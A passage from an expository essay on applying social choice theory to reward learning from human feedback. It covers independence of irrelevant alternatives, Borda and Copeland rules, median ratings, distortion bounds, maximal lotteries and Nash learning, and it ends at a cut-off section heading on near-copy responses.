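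Dhillon and Mertens avoid the first kind of dependence by assuming that the list already contains each person's best and worst possible options. For a model's replies, somebody would have to decide what those are, and the decision would affect how much influence people have over ordinary matters. Suppose Ann and Ben care equally about a model's tone, but the worst reply Ben can imagine is so terrible that his utilities span ten times the range of Ann's. Scaling each person's utilities by their full range would then give Ben's views on tone a tenth of the weight of Ann's. A developer might avoid some of this by defining utilities over features of replies, such as accuracy and politeness, instead of over a list of replies.

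People may also rescale their ratings themselves. An annotator asked to rate replies from 1 to 10 might give the best reply in a batch a 10 and the worst a 1, even if all of them are mediocre. The developer's rule would still satisfy IIA for the ratings it receives, but those ratings would already depend on which other replies were in the batch.

### Exaggerated ratings and the median

Ratings give people an obvious way to increase their influence. Suppose five annotators honestly rate two replies from 0 to 10:

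| Annotator | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 31 |
| Median | 5 | 6 |

Reply B wins on the total. If annotator 1 instead gives A 10 and B 0, A wins by 30 to 25. If all five exaggerate like this, the total reflects only how many people prefer each reply, not how strongly. Paid annotators, who may not care how the model turns out, are probably less tempted to exaggerate than members of the public who vote on its principles.

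Ranking options by their median rating offers some protection against exaggeration. After annotator 1 exaggerates, the medians are still 5 for A and 6 for B. Raising A from 8 to 10 has no effect because 8 was already above the median, and lowering B to 0 leaves its median at 6 because annotator 5 also gave B a 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that with an odd number of people, median grading satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they refer to grades instead of rankings. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a refined version, majority judgment, in 2007.

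Taking the median requires less of the scale than adding ratings does. The step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 6 to 7, so words such as "good" and "acceptable" can replace numbers. But a "good" from Ann must mean the same as a "good" from Ben. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

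Exaggeration can still work if it moves a rating across the median. Suppose three annotators rate A at 8, 5 and 4, and B at 7, 6 and 3. B wins with a median of 6 to A's 5. If the first annotator, who prefers A, lowers B's rating to 0, B's median drops to 3 and A wins. B's win under honest ratings is also hard to defend, since two of the three annotators prefer A and A has the higher total.

A rule that ignores how extreme dishonest ratings are must also ignore how extreme honest ones are. In Pearce's example, four of the five children rate x slightly above y, so the median picks x no matter how low the dying child rates it.

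### What pairwise choices reveal about total welfare

Developers could collect ratings, but in standard RLHF they ask annotators which of two responses is better. Suppose each person i has a utility r_i(y) for response y on a common scale, and the developer wants the response with the highest average. What the developer learns from a large number of annotators is how often people choose y over z, which is the average over all of them of

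F(r_i(y) − r_i(z)).

Here F is the link function, which turns a person's utility gap into a probability of choosing y. In the Bradley–Terry model, F is logistic. Halpern and colleagues explain that unless F is linear, these frequencies cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average utility, even with only two responses and unlimited data.

With a linear link, averaging the probabilities is equivalent to averaging the gaps. Suppose F(t) = 1/2 + t/2 for gaps between −1 and 1. Someone with a gap of 0.8 chooses y 90 per cent of the time, and someone with a gap of −0.4 does so 30 per cent of the time. The average of these frequencies is 60 per cent, which is also the frequency for the average gap, 0.2.

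The logistic function flattens out at both ends, so a very large gap hardly changes the frequency more than a fairly large one. Compare two populations that both choose y over z 46 per cent of the time:

- In the first, everyone is alike and has a gap of about −0.16, so z is better on average.
- In the second, a fifth of the people choose y 98 per cent of the time, which means a gap of about 3.9. The rest choose it 33 per cent of the time, a gap of about −0.7. The average gap is then about 0.21 in favour of y.

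The developer sees the same data in both cases, but a different response is better in each. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, the frequencies contain even less information, because a person who barely prefers y gives the same answer as one who strongly prefers it. A rule's distortion, which is how much welfare it can lose in the worst case, is a separate question.

The problem is worse for a developer who also cares about how evenly utility is spread. In an example from the survey, y gives everyone a utility of 2, while z gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, is higher for y. If each annotator makes a single comparison, a population split evenly between opposite preferences looks the same as one in which everyone is indifferent, because both choose each response half the time.

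Asking each person more than one question can separate such cases. Suppose the developer asked everyone in the two 46 per cent populations to compare y and z twice, and the answers were independent. About 21 per cent of the uniform population would choose y both times, compared with about 28 per cent of the divided one. Real annotators would remember their first answer, so the second question has to involve different responses, and the developer needs a model that connects the two comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues and, separately, Ge and colleagues have studied models in which utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough in these models to work out how preferences are distributed across the population. The developer can then pursue any welfare objective, including an egalitarian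 one.

Other methods can also get more information from each annotator. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show, in a model with hidden utilities, that asking people to pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two identifies their preferences almost completely, again under structural assumptions. Response times may also help, since people may decide faster when one response seems much better to them. But response times also depend on how long the replies are and how fast each person reads.

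These methods still need a common unit for different people's utilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, that unit comes from assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so someone who chooses y 98 per cent of the time counts as caring almost four times as much as someone who does so 73 per cent of the time. The second person may care just as much but read less carefully. If someone's utilities were ten times as large and their choices correspondingly noisier, their answers would follow the same pattern. Without the assumption of equal noise, the developer again has a separate scale for each person, which is the situation in Sen's theorem.

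## How much does the extra information help, and how often does it change the ranking?

Maskin defends the Borda count by arguing that an option's place on a ballot suggests something about strength of preference, but he doesn't show how much a group gains by using that evidence. Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, measured the gain for choices between two options.

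In one extreme case, 51 of 100 voters rank x first, y second and then a hundred other options. The other 49 rank y first, then the hundred other options, and x last. Majority voting puts x above y by 51 to 49, while the Borda count puts y above x by 10,049 points to 5,151. The Borda result looks better because the 49 probably care much more about the choice between x and y than the 51 do. Checking whether such guesses are usually right requires knowing the voters' utilities.

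### Picking the better of two options

Suppose each voter gets a numerical utility from each option, on a scale common to everyone. If a rule ranks x above y or the reverse, its pairwise distortion for that pair is

total utility of the better option ÷ total utility of the option ranked higher.

This ratio is 1 if the rule ranks the pair correctly. If the options' totals are 110 and 100 and the rule ranks the worse one higher, the ratio is 1.1. In a spatial version, voters and options are points, and each voter wants an option close by. The ratio is then the voters' total distance to the option ranked higher, divided by their total distance to the better option.

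Majority voting on each pair is the benchmark, because it satisfies IIA and so ignores the other options. Delemazure and colleagues compared it with the Borda count, plurality, half-approval (a point for every option in the top half of a ballot) and Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes. They used groups of 30 voters, up to 15 options and 10,000 random profiles from each of three sources:

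- utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1
- voters and options placed at random on a plane
- a real dataset in which 95 people rated 16 bars from 1 to 5, with the ratings treated as utilities

The Borda count and Copeland's rule did better than majority voting, and their average distortion fell as the number of options grew. Plurality did worse than majority voting and declined as options were added, because it counts only each voter's first choice. Half-approval stayed close to majority voting.

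For a typical pair of options, even majority voting loses at most a few per cent of welfare on average. With two options and random utilities, the highest average distortion was about 1.11, with two voters, and it fell towards 1 in larger groups because the two options' total utilities tend to move closer together. For the worst pair in each profile, the losses are closer to tenths of welfare than hundredths, and the Borda count and Copeland's rule have a larger advantage.

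The uniform utilities favour the Borda count because, when there are many options, the share of options a voter ranks below x is close to that voter's utility for x. The points therefore almost reproduce the missing ratings. The bar ratings are a more independent test, though a small one. In one spatial setting, where voters and options lie at random on a line instead of a plane, the Borda count loses to majority voting on average.

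### Who chooses the other options?

Delemazure and colleagues also worked out the worst case when voters and options lie on a line. Suppose half the voters are at y and the other half are midway between x and y but slightly prefer x. If the tie goes to x, the voters' total distance to x is three times their total distance to y. Majority voting can never do worse than this, however many options there are.

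An option between x and y would reveal the problem, because voters at y would rank it above x and voters in the middle would not rank it below both. The table gives the worst distortion over all voter positions, first with the other options placed to help the rule and then with them placed to mislead it. Here m is the total number of options, including x and y.

| Rule | Helpful options | With m = 11 | Misleading options | With m = 11 |
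|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Copeland's rule | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Plurality | 3 | 3 | no limit | no limit |
| Borda count | (m + 1)/(m − 1) | 1.2 | 2m − 1 | 21 |
| Odd Borda | (2m − 1)/(2m − 3) | 1.11 | 4m − 5 | 39 |

The Odd Borda variant gives 0 points for last place, 1 for second last, then 3, 5, 7 and so on. Copeland's rule gains nothing when preferences follow a line, because majority voting already produces a ranking.

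The helpful options are evenly spaced between x and y. In the misleading case with 11 options, ten voters and nine extra options are very close to x, placed so that the ten voters rank x second last and y last. An eleventh voter is near the midpoint between x and y and ranks y first and x last. Each of the ten gives x one point more than y, and the eleventh gives y ten points more than x, so x and y tie. If the tie goes to y, the voters' total distance from the chosen option is about 21 times what it would have been with x.

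Delemazure and colleagues consider evenly spread options more natural than a cluster at one point, and they expect typical results to be closer to the good case. Their view is plausible for facilities along a road but less obviously right for replies from a language model, which can produce many versions of the same answer.

The growth of the worst case with m also depends on voters' ballots containing no random errors. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) uses a model in which each voter fills the ballot from the top by repeatedly applying Luce's rule, giving an option with utility u the weight e^(βu). A higher β means less noise. The measure here is ordinary distortion, which compares the winner with the best of all the options. For both the Borda count and Copeland's rule it is at most

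β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which does not depend on the number of options. The bound is about 2.2 for β = 1 and 5.1 for β = 5. It rises as the noise falls, because less noisy ballots contain less information about how strong people's preferences are.

### How often could other preferences reverse a result?

None of this shows how often the ranking of two options depends on the others. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, simulated elections and counted violations of Arrow's conditions. They counted a profile as violating IIA if voters could change the collective order of some pair without changing their own orders of that pair. The figures below are for 10,000 voters, with every possible tally of ballots equally likely.

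| Rule | IIA violations, 3 options | IIA violations, 4 options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, instant-runoff | 100% | 100% |
| Copeland's rule | 99.98% | 100% |
| Borda count | 84.12% | 99.90% |
| Ranked pairs | 75.87% | 98.66% |

Among the rules that always produce a ranking, ranked pairs has the fewest IIA violations. Pairwise majority voting never violates IIA, but it fails to produce a transitive ranking in 6 per cent of the profiles with three options, 24 per cent with four and 67 per cent with six.

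The Borda count's high violation rate follows from the two-thirds threshold. With three options, x's lead over y survives every change in how voters rank z only if more than two-thirds of voters prefer x to y, so a profile passes only if every pair has a majority that large. For a very large electorate, an exact calculation gives a violation rate of about 88 per cent. The simulated figure is slightly lower because Pandit and Cutrone searched for reversals at random and could miss some. With five or more options, almost every profile fails under every rule that violates IIA, so a pass-or-fail test barely distinguishes these rules.

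Violations of independence look much rarer if we count only spoilers, losing candidates whose removal would change the winner. Mary Peltola won Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives, which used instant-runoff voting. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) shows that Nick Begich would have won if Sarah Palin, who lost, had not been on the ballot. It adds that such cases are rare in American instant-runoff elections. Pandit and Cutrone's count is broader because it includes any imaginable change of preferences that reverses any pair.

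### Degrees of violation

A graded measure of IIA lies between these two counts. To compute it, one removes each option in turn from every ballot, applies the rule again and compares the new order of the remaining options with the old one. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that no single removal changes the order. A rule that always scores 1 also satisfies Arrow's condition. Removing every option except x and y, one at a time, would never change the order of x and y, so their order can depend only on how voters rank x against y.

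A companion measure relaxes unanimity. For each pair of options that a ranking orders against the majority, the measure divides the number of voters who agree with the ranking by the number who disagree. The score is the smallest of these ratios, or 1 if the ranking overrules no majority. A score of 0 means that the ranking contradicts every voter on at least one pair. In these terms, Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three options, only a dictatorship scores 1 for independence and above 0 for unanimity on every profile.

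The 23 ballots with a majority cycle show how the two measures work:

| Rule | Ranking | Removals that change the order | Unanimity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny's rule | B, C, A | C | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| Borda count | C, B, A | A or C | 10/13 = 0.77 |
| Instant-runoff | A, B, C | B | 8/15 = 0.53 |

Every ranking of these three options puts at least one pair in the opposite order from the majority's preference. Removing the third option leaves that pair to a majority vote, which reverses their order.

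With complete ballots and m options, the Borda count's unanimity score never falls below 1/(m − 1), since it can overrule a majority of at most m − 1 to one. Plurality and instant-runoff voting have no positive lower bound, because a candidate with a single first place can rank above one with none, even if every other voter prefers the one with none. The same can happen under 2-approval and 3-approval, which give a point to each candidate in a voter's top two or top three. Ranked pairs always achieves the highest possible unanimity score, because it rejects a majority only if that majority forms a cycle with others at least as large, and any ranking has to overrule at least one majority in that cycle.

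Scottish local elections provide real ballots for testing these measures. In Renfrewshire's Ward 2 in 2022, five candidates stood, and all five rules put the same one first:

| Rule | Independence | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 2-approval | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 3-approval | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Plurality | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The single transferable vote, which Scotland uses to fill several seats at once, eliminates candidates in rounds. It gives the same full ranking as plurality here, so both have a unanimity score of 0.44, which means they overrule a majority of about 69 per cent. Their independence scores differ because removing a candidate changes their rankings differently.

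In more than 1,000 Scottish elections from 2012, 2017 and 2022, most with six to nine candidates, the Borda count most often scores highest on both measures. It also does best on sets of 1,000 artificial ballots from a Bradley–Terry-type model. With more candidates, rankings tend to be more stable but also to overrule more majorities. These comparisons leave out ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule, so they show that the Borda count is more stable than some common rules, but not that it is the most stable rule available.

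The ballots add some uncertainty, because voters filling three or four seats often rank only that many candidates, and someone has to decide how many Borda points the others get. One method gives each unranked candidate the average of the remaining points. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) proves that under this method, a candidate who loses every pairwise vote cannot win, just as with complete ballots.

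### From nine candidates to thousands of responses

The Borda count can use a lot of information from the other options while depending little on any one of them. Removing one option changes the gap between x and y on a ballot by at most one point. In the example with 51 and 49 voters, y stays ahead of x after any 99 of the hundred extra options are removed, and x moves ahead only when the last one is removed too. A rule can therefore score high on the graded measure, which tracks how far the order moves when one option is removed, and still show a large gain on pairwise distortion, which measures what the other options jointly reveal about welfare.

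For a developer, this means losing one response out of 1,000 should rarely matter much to a Borda ranking. But 1,000 responses form 499,500 pairs, so even if only one pair in a thousand changed order, there would be about 500 reversals. Replacing the whole set can have a larger effect, because many one-point changes in the same direction can add up. The Scottish scores do not cover replacing the whole set. Council candidates are also separate people who decided to stand, whereas a model can write hundreds of replies that differ in a few words.

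Annotators also reveal less than voters do. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a case in which each person makes a single comparison and one option gives higher average welfare than any other, but every comparison is equally likely to go either way. No rule can identify the best option from such data, and every rule has some labelling of the m options under which it chooses the best one with probability at most 1/m. The gains Delemazure and colleagues found came from complete rankings.

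As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured IIA violations on human preference data collected for AI training. Of the closest studies, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests RLHF on synthetic preferences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) replaces a third response and checks whether the preference between the first two reverses, but its evaluators are language models. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tests a single AI decision model, Jev, on bank customers' queries. Adding an unrelated or merely similar answer changed Jev's top choice in 5 to 6 per cent of cases, and adding a paraphrase of an existing answer changed it in 15 per cent. For contested queries, the figures were 14 to 16 per cent and 31 per cent. These figures measure inconsistency in one system's choices and involve no aggregation of group preferences. A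 developer could measure violations on existing human preference data by deleting some responses, refitting the reward model and counting how many of the remaining pairs change order.

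## Has standard training from human feedback already dropped the condition?

Even without measurements on human data, a theorem shows that reward models can violate IIA. If a Bradley–Terry reward model can give each response whatever score fits best, and the developer has unlimited comparisons, the scores rank the responses by a version of the Borda count. The Borda count violates IIA, so a developer who trains a reward model in the standard way has already dropped the condition.

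### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

Take a single prompt, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer response y to response z, counting ties as half. The developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently from the comparison distribution D. The Borda score of y is the chance that a random person prefers y to a random response from D:

Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D.

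If D makes every response equally likely, this gives the same ranking as the ordinary Borda count. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores r that minimise

L(r) = −E[P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))], with y and z drawn from D,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the two rankings agree. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each score is zero. For the score of y, that derivative is D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)], so every response that D can produce satisfies

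Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The function f(t) = E[σ(t − r(z))] is strictly increasing in t, and the equation gives Borda(y) = f(r(y)). One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Zermelo derived the equation for Borda(y) in 1929 in a paper on tournament results, and Bradley and Terry (1952) and Ford (1957) rediscovered it. They all assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2009 when they compared Zermelo's method with Borda voting, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2024.

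Whether the fitted model satisfies IIA depends on whether one set of scores explains everybody's choices. If it does, the model recovers those scores whatever the other responses are, so adding a response cannot reverse the order of two others. If no single set of scores fits all the pairs, as one would expect when people disagree, the other responses start to matter, because the model matches each response's average success against the pool even when that means getting some individual pairs wrong.

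Some researchers nevertheless write that RLHF satisfies IIA. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* attributes this to the term's two meanings and says that Xu and colleagues, who made the claim in 2023, meant Luce's IIA, a condition on choice probabilities, rather than Arrow's.

The theorem also applies outside training. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out that leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit one Bradley–Terry model to the votes of many users, in effect rank AI systems by Borda score. The order of two systems on such a leaderboard can therefore depend on which other systems are included.

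### Five voters and three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Jackpot!* with five people who rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins with 7 Borda points, while blue gets 6 and green 2. Without green, blue beats red by 3 votes to 2.

If all pairs are equally common in this example, solving the equations shows that the reward model's best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

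| Comparison | Share of voters | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

The model predicts that most people prefer red to blue, although most prefer blue. But the shares it predicts for red in red's two comparisons add up to 140 per cent, as the real shares do, and the shares it predicts for blue add up to 120 per cent, which also matches the real total.

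Removing green is a change of menu. To get a violation of Arrow's condition itself, keep all three colours and let the first two voters move green below blue. Nobody has changed their order of red and blue, but blue now leads by 8 points to 7. (Green then loses every comparison, so its best-fitting score falls without limit. Developers can prevent this with a small penalty on large scores. If all responses are equally likely to appear, a penalty on the squared scores keeps the Borda order, because it only adds another increasing term to f.)

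Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red the wrong answer because a majority ranks blue first. But if red is x, blue is y and green is z, the example has the same pattern as Scenario 3, which Maskin uses to defend the Borda count. So the example proves that RLHF violates IIA, but whether that is a fault depends on whether green's position in the rankings reflects strength of preference.

Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over ones backed by a narrower majority. Critics complain that it rewards blandness.

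The next stage of training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the idealised case, the trained model's probability of giving response y is proportional to

π_base(y) · e^(k·r(y)),

where π_base(y) is its probability before this training and k sets how strongly the training follows the reward. Red's lead over blue is about 0.31. With k = 1, training multiplies the odds of red against blue by about 1.4, and with k = 10 by about 21. If the model originally said "blue" 50 times as often as "red", it would still say "blue" more often in both cases. The Borda order therefore determines which responses training raises the most, but not which one ends up most common.

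### Majority labels

The theorem assumes that the reward model's training data records disagreement. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems instead collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's verdict, so a 60 to 40 split is recorded the same way as a unanimous vote. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these labels gives Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat. For the colours, blue beats two others, red beats one and green beats none, so blue, the majority's favourite, comes first.

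With this change, the method picks the Condorcet winner when one exists, but it still violates IIA. On the 23 ballots of the earlier example, Copeland's rule ties A, B and C because each wins one majority vote. If every voter moves C to the bottom, A ranks above B, even though no voter has changed their order of A and B.

Many datasets have only one label per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and Condorcet winners in this case. But the majority for a pair is then just one evaluator's answer, which may differ from what most people would say.

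### Reward models that overrule everybody

The Borda count violates IIA but satisfies weak Pareto, and so does a reward model whose score for each response can be set freely. But real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, and this restriction can make them violate weak Pareto as well.

A small example shows how. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, detail and politeness. Everyone likes politeness, 60 per cent of people like detail, and 40 per cent dislike it so much that it outweighs politeness. The developer collects comparisons on three pairs:

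| Difference between the replies | Comparisons | Share choosing the first reply |
|---|---|---|
| First has 1 more unit of detail | 1,000 | 60% |
| First has 3 more units of detail and 1 more of politeness | 1,000 | 60% |
| First has 1 more unit of politeness | 10 | 100% |

Fitted to the first pair alone, the model would give detail a weight of about 0.41. With that weight, it would predict from the three units of detail that 77 per cent choose the first reply in the second pair, even if politeness had no weight. Only 60 per cent do, and the model can explain the shortfall by giving politeness a negative weight. The best-fitting weights are about 0.33 for detail and −0.55 for politeness. With these weights, the model gives the lower score in the third pair to the reply that everybody prefers. That pair supplies only ten of the 2,010 comparisons, so it has little influence on the fit.

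This example depends on having few comparisons of the third pair. But Ge and colleagues proved, and Halpern and colleagues restate, that the failure can happen even when the developer knows every annotator's preference on every pair. The theorem covers linear reward models fitted with any of a wide family of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Using a different loss from this family or adding more annotators would not remove the problem. According to the survey, Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to richer reward models.

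*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports a possible repair by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), who can make a reward model respect unanimity and pairwise majorities by giving some comparisons more weight in the Bradley–Terry loss. Unanimity is rare in real data, so few developers will see this exact failure. But the failure means that developers can't assume a reward model has the Borda count's good properties just because the idealised version does.

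### Choosing a lottery

The main rival to a reward model avoids scores altogether. It uses a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Fishburn developed it in 1984. Let M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y) be the majority margin of y over z. A distribution p is a maximal lottery if, for every other distribution q,

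E[M(y, z)] ≥ 0, with y drawn from p and z drawn from q.

A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy for a game in which two players each pick a response, and the player whose response most people prefer wins an amount equal to the margin. A computer can find this strategy quickly when the list of responses is finite. If one response beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so it picks blue in the example with five voters. In a symmetrical cycle of three, each option gets a probability of one third.

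In the 23 ballots, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11, so each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Against B, for instance, the lottery wins by 1 vote when it draws A and loses by 3 when it draws C. It draws A three times as often as C, so it breaks even on average.

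These lotteries satisfy a form of IIA. Brandl and Brandt proved in 2020 that, under conditions on people's preferences between lotteries (mainly that the preferences are continuous, convex and in a certain sense symmetric), exactly one way of combining them satisfies anonymity, Pareto and a version of IIA for lotteries. In this version, the group's preferences between lotteries over some subset of the options depend only on individuals' preferences between those same lotteries. Under that rule, the maximal lottery is the group's top choice.

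Arrow's impossibility doesn't apply because the group's preferences need not be transitive. For the 23 ballots, the group prefers A for certain to B for certain, B to C, and C to A, but a best lottery still exists. So this approach gives up a complete transitive ranking to keep pairwise independence, whereas the Borda count does the opposite.

The group's choice can still depend on other options. Removing a response that has no probability in the lottery changes nothing, because a lottery that no distribution beats is still unbeaten when there are fewer distributions to compare it with. Maximal lotteries therefore satisfy menu consistency. But on the 23 ballots, the lottery gives C a probability of 1/11 and picks B more than twice as often as A. If C is removed, A beats B by 12 to 11 and wins with certainty. Halpern and colleagues also note that near-copies of a response can affect the lottery.

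Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that even if no single response beats every other by majority vote, there is always a Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. People may disagree about the best summary of the French Revolution, but most may prefer any summary in some good group to any summary outside it. This is reassuring only if the group is small. If a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any response to any other, the Smith set contains nearly every response.

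### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Munos and colleagues turned the game into a training method called Nash learning from human feedback. The developer replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. The language model then learns to produce responses that do as well as possible against the strongest opposing model. The solution for a single prompt is a maximal lottery if there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this still holds when some people are indifferent between two responses, as long as those people choose at random.

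In practice, the opponent is usually the language model itself. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), for example, the model generates several responses, and each one's reward is its average probability of beating the others. This reward is a Borda score, but the pool consists of the model's own current responses, which change during training.

At first, the model names all three colours about equally often, and red has the highest reward because it beats green unanimously. Green has the lowest reward, so the model names it less and less often. Red's reward exceeds blue's only while green makes up more than a fifth of responses. Below that share, blue's reward is higher, and eventually the model names only blue. A standard reward model's scores would still reflect red's wins over green, because its comparison data stay the same.

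### Testing both methods on a small language model

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the two methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They prompted the model to choose its favourite colour from a list. For each of 2,048 comparisons, they drew two colours at random and one of the simulated voters, then recorded which colour that voter preferred. They trained one copy of Gemma with standard RLHF and another with SPO.

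| Simulated voters | RLHF names | SPO names |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters, all three colours | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| Same voters, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three voters in a cycle | Green always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory. Adding green switches RLHF's answer from blue to red but doesn't change SPO's. In the cycle, RLHF arbitrarily picks one colour, although none has a better claim than the others.

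The experiment removes green from both the data and the prompt, so it tests a change of menu rather than Arrow's condition. It also includes only one profile with an irrelevant option, and blue is a Condorcet winner in that profile. Maximal lotteries always pick a Condorcet winner, so they were bound to pass. Removing one colour from a profile with a majority cycle would have been a harder test.

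The setup also made things easier for SPO. The RLHF copy learned from a trained reward model, but the SPO copy got its preference probabilities directly from the dataset, so it never had to predict preferences between responses that nobody had compared. That hardly matters with three possible answers, but with open-ended text the preference model would have to generalise as a reward model does, and it could go wrong in similar ways. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which Nash learning outperformed RLHF at summarising text, but those studies used another language model as the judge, and they compared the quality of the summaries without testing for independence.

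### How much welfare can each method lose?

A method can depend on irrelevant options and still serve people well, so comparing the two by welfare is also useful. Gölz and colleagues do so using distortion, measured in average utility. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person who values y more than z by a gap g chooses y with probability σ(η · g). The parameter η measures how sharply choices follow utility, and is the same as β in the earlier bound for noisy ballots. With η = 5, someone with the largest possible gap, 1, chooses the better response 99 per cent of the time.

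Some loss is unavoidable, because the logistic function exaggerates weak preferences compared with strong ones. Suppose η is 5 and 195 of 1,000 people value y at 1 and z at 0, while the other 805 value y at 0 and z at 0.1. People then choose y over z 49.8 per cent of the time, so both the Borda count and the maximal lottery pick z. But the average utility of y is 0.195, about 2.4 times that of z. A utility gap of 0.1 shifts a person's choice probability 12 percentage points from 50 per cent, while a gap of 1 shifts it only 49 points, so each unit of utility has about two and a half times as much effect in the smaller gap.

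As the small gap shrinks further, this ratio approaches

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.5 for η = 5 and close to η/2 for large η. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion if each person makes only one comparison. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this bound.

They proved that the distortion of the Borda winner, which RLHF chooses when nothing ties it to its starting model, is at least about η for large η and at most of order η². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, by Alipour and Goyal, has since narrowed this range. Its upper bound is exactly twice the bound for maximal lotteries, so the Borda count's guarantee is at worst half as good. This guarantee applies to a Borda count that weights all options equally, whereas a reward model weights them by how often they appear in comparisons.

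Copeland's rule has the same upper bound on distortion as the Borda count, so using majority labels doesn't improve the guarantee. Randomising seems to help. Alipour and Goyal show that for large η, any rule that picks a single winner from pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5η/8. These are worst-case results, and they don't show which method would serve real users better.

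The difference grows when the trained model has to stay close to its starting point, as in most real training. The model then can't put all its probability on the top response, so the gaps between scores matter as well as the order of the scores. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η in this setting. If the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed η. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem in their analysis. Nash learning keeps its bound of about η/2 regardless of the starting model, how far the trained model may move from it, and how the comparisons are chosen.

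Haghtalab, one of the three, later qualified this verdict with Oko, Ulichney and other colleagues in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 ICML paper. They analyse RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards and find that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model tends to produce. In a representative case, the distortion grows in proportion to ηB, apart from logarithmic factors, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparisons and in the starting model's output. If some response is 20 times as common in the comparisons as in the model's output, B must be at least about 3.

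Without any mismatch, the distortion of RLHF is of order η, the best possible up to a constant factor. Oko and colleagues conclude that RLHF is a decent way to maximise average utility, even when people disagree. Switching to Nash learning can therefore improve guaranteed welfare much less for a developer who asks people to compare the starting model's own responses than for one who reuses comparisons of another model's output.

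## What happens when many of the options are near-copies?

A drawback of comparing a model's own responses is that many of them are near-copies of one another. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for a given prompt, a language model puts most of its probability on a few kinds of answer, so sampling produces each kind many times, with changes in wording, order or length. How many versions of an answer reach the annotators depends on how the developer samples and filters responses, and may have little to do with what people want.

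Halpern and colleagues argue this point without measuring it, but one dataset offers some evidence. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) analyses 2,581 small deliberations in which five people ranked four statements. A language model wrote the statements to summarise the participants' opinions on topics such as universal basic income. In 36.5 per cent of the groups, all five people ranked the same two statements next to each other, compared with 17.3 per cent expected from random rankings. Some of the excess probably comes from agreement about quality, because when five people submit the same ranking, every neighbouring pair counts, however different the statements are.

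### A copy that changes the winner

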